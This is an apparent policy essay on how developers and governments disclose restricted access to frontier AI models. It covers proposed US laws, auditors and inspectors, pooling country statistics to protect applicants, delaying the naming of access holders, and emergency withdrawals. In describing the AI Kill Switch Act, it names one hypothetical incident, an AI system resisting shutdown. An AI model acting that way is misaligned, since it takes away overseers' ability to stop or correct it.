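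Until a final order existed, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The developer could ask the department for a hearing, but the Secretary would have 30 days to decide, longer than the June controls lasted.

The bill would also be the only route for restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials who cited a different reason, such as the diversion to foreign military intelligence that the June letter emphasised, could argue that the bill didn't apply and send another private letter. To close this gap, the Center for American Progress proposes applying its disclosure and court-access requirements, and possibly a congressional override, to any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used".

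For ordinary releases, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a report on each new model, including any generally applicable restrictions, which could cover an access rule. But a developer could delay publishing the report while it supplied the model under confidentiality terms for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the Commerce Department. Project Glasswing began under terms like these, so a similar programme could run for months before its report was published.

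Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they followed their own published safety framework, and publish a summary of the result. The auditor could see unredacted records, though the developer could require that the review take place at its own offices and ban note-taking. The bill doesn't list access rules among the framework's required contents, but if a developer included one, the auditor would check whether the developer followed it.

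The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is closer to keeping files sealed and letting Congress inspect them. After a serious incident, such as a system resisting shutdown, the Homeland Security Secretary could order the developer to suspend particular users or shut the system down. The Secretary would have to report the order to Congress but not to the public. The developer would have to tell users about the order as far as practicable. That amounts to publication if the product has hundreds of millions of users, but news about a restricted model with 640 holders might never leave the group.

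The Kill Switch bill offers a quicker route to court than the FRONTIER Act. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. A federal appeals court could then review the order.

Anthropic's draft bill became public only because Politico obtained it in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, could be paid by the laboratories they evaluate, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. The damage threshold for blocking a model resembles the FRONTIER Act's. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington would decide whether to block a model.

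Court files are usually open unless a judge seals them, so outsiders might learn more from a hearing than from a private letter, but a hearing is slower. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company has promised to revise the draft.

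Anthropic says the draft puts its June policy framework into law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises that framework. It would have developers publish test summaries, safety frameworks, system cards and regular risk reports. These documents wouldn't cover who may use a model.

Anthropic's chief executive has made the proposal closest to a full inspector. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and the overall pace of development. None of these principles concerns the choice of users, but embedded evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's, so they could read application files if their terms allowed it. Anthropic has already started working with some embedded evaluators voluntarily.

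Amodei's speed limit also shows a weakness of publishing only the rule. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026). Outsiders can check compliance with the waiting period only if the company also publishes the period's start and end dates.

Senator Mark Warner's bill would replace the White House's voluntary arrangement with mandatory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). An agency that takes part in decisions can't also independently check them, so the bill would need another overseer.

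The best ideas for which totals to publish come from the study of academic access programmes. Lavinda also followed one case at an American university, in which a researcher who had won 25 seats asked the university whether a supervised team could use them. The system created a support ticket, but 18 days later nobody had given a substantive answer.

Lavinda proposes that programmes report what share of awards people use, how long recipients take to first use them, whether the recipient's institution has cleared the work, whether the work is still going after a set period, and who is accountable for added users. In the invented programme, these figures might show that 100 of the 640 holders had never used the model.

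Lavinda also wants institutions to publish who decides, what evidence they need, how long decisions take and how to appeal. A developer could publish the same information, along with the number of applications it had left unanswered, which a count of refusals would not include.

### Hiding three applicants from a small state

Suppose the invented programme publishes its results by country. Five countries have many applicants, and another fourteen have 60 in total. One of the fourteen is a small state whose only applicants were its cybersecurity agency, its largest bank and a telecoms company, and the developer refused all three.

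A row reading "3 applied, 0 granted, 3 refused" names nobody, but anyone who knows that an organisation from that state applied can tell from the row that the developer refused it. The agency may have told its parliament that it was applying, for example, and the bank may have told its insurer.

Deleting only that row would not hide its figures, because a reader can recover them by subtraction. The rows for the other 18 countries add up to 997 applications and 357 refusals, while the published totals are 1,000 and 360.

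Pooling all fourteen small groups avoids this:

| Country | Applied | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 600 | 386 | 214 |
| United Kingdom | 130 | 84 | 46 |
| Germany | 90 | 58 | 32 |
| Japan | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| South Korea | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| Fourteen other countries | 60 | 34 | 26 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | 360 |

Someone who knows that the agency applied can now learn only that 43 per cent of applicants in its group failed, which is not much more than the 36 per cent for the whole programme. The developer also has to check its other tables. If it published a second table by region, and the small state was the only pooled country in its region, readers could again work out that state's results by subtraction.

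A sensible rule would require each group to have at least, say, ten applicants and a mixture of results. If the developer had refused all 60 applicants in the pooled group, the row would reveal that each of them was refused, despite the group's size.

Pooling could hide a developer that refused everyone from certain small or poor countries, which is something critics of these programmes worry about. The inspector should therefore get the unpooled table and report publicly whether any country's applicants did worse than their evidence explains. The report should not name the country if that would expose someone.

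### What a delay changes

A register of access grants does less harm if it publishes names only after a stolen account is no longer worth much. A 2026 model of how developers should time releases gives a rough idea of how long that takes.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer that can give a new model to defenders before everyone else. A defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, or infer it from the repair, and build an attack. If both get the model on the same day, both speed up, and the defender ends up little better off. If the defender gets it first, many repairs are in place before the attacker is ready.

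In the model, the best head start for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was 168 days (24 rounds of seven days). It cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27.

That figure depends on several assumptions:

- The defender has two flaws to deal with. With only one, the best head start falls to 12 rounds, or 84 days.
- Attackers use the previous generation of model until the head start ends.
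- Users finish installing a repair nine weeks after it ships, a figure based on industry data.
- Each week of delay costs the developer a fixed amount, which the researchers chose because no public data exist.
- The defender can see the attacker's progress, and the attacker cares only about causing damage.
- The models' abilities are estimates from a panel of five expert characters, all played by GPT-5.1, that read test results.

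When the researchers varied the ability estimates, some head start remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of runs. They are much less confident about how long it should be, and warn that the model identifies a strategy rather than a precise duration.

It would be safer for a register to name a holder when a comparable model goes on general release or the holder's access ends, whichever comes first, and to use the 168 days only for planning. Project Glasswing launched on 7 April 2026, so a register that named its members after 168 days would have done so on 22 September. The model assumes that the public gets the new AI system when the head start ends, but Anthropic was still restricting Mythos models in October. A stolen account would have been almost as useful to a thief on 23 September as on the day before.

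A rival model removes the assumption that attackers wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that well-resourced attackers may steal a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. A head start helps only if the chosen defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before public release. If defenders finish at an average rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

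μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers take a little over a year on average (λ = 0.95). With a head start of 168 days, defenders succeed about 83 per cent of the time if they need two months on average, but only about half the time if they need six. At the same rate, a sophisticated attacker has a 35 per cent chance of getting a substitute before the 168 days are over. Secrecy about names does little to stop an attacker who has a substitute, but it still matters against ordinary criminals who have no other way to get such a model.

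Delaying the publication of holders' names also hides any favouritism until the names come out. If a political party's committee had been given access after 19 May 2026, a 168-day delay would have kept the public from learning about it until after the November midterm elections. The inspector should therefore get every name on the day access is granted.

A delay helps refused applicants much less. If the invented programme published its 360 refusals a year late, and 130 of those organisations had since gained access, the register would still stigmatise the other 230.

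### Emergency withdrawals

Suppose a contractor's account starts attacking a hospital. The developer should cut off access without warning, because the account may have been stolen and a warning would alert the thief. But the contractor would then be a victim, so the developer should tell it the reason the same day through another channel.

Publishing the name at that stage could ruin an innocent firm. The developer could instead tell the inspector within three days, the same limit the FRONTIER Act sets for telling Congress about an order. The developer could then hear the contractor's side and either confirm the withdrawal within 30 days or restore access. It would name the contractor only after confirming serious misuse.

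Suppose the developer in the invented programme makes 16 emergency withdrawals in the year. Seven follow stolen accounts, five the developer's own mistakes, three security lapses by holders, and one deliberate misuse. The developer would publish a count for each cause and name only the deliberate misuser. The public could then see that the developer's mistakes led to almost a third of the withdrawals, which would help them judge the developer more than the names of the seven theft victims would.

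Withdrawing a whole model needs more publicity because millions of people may notice immediately. Whoever orders the withdrawal should announce it the same day, giving the legal basis, whom it affects and what would end it, but not the technical evidence. The FRONTIER Act already requires the written order to include the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, so the Commerce Secretary could publish a redacted provisional order on the day it takes effect with little extra work. A short amendment could require this.

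### Decisions that governments make

Governments should disclose more than companies do, because an organisation that a government turns away may have no other supplier. A government should publish its rule for granting access before applying it, and announce each decision about a whole model.

When a company limits access because officials asked it to, the public record should name both the company and the officials. OpenAI did part of this in June when it announced GPT-5.6 and said that the government had requested the limited preview, as the Center for American Progress notes. The government should also keep a list of every customer its officials objected to, and an inspector from outside the responsible department should be able to read it.

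After the delay described above, officials could publish the names of approved partners, omitting a name only for a specific security reason. Combined counts are enough for foreign agencies, because naming them can strain diplomatic relations. Congress should get all the names immediately and in confidence, much as Public Law 119-34 already gives two committees the names in certain export applications. A committee's senior opposition member should have the same access as its chair.

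The government should give written reasons and a hearing to any organisation it turns away. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the developer could ask for a hearing on a provisional order. A hospital that lost access to its model because of such an order could eventually read about it, but would have to rely on the developer to argue its case.
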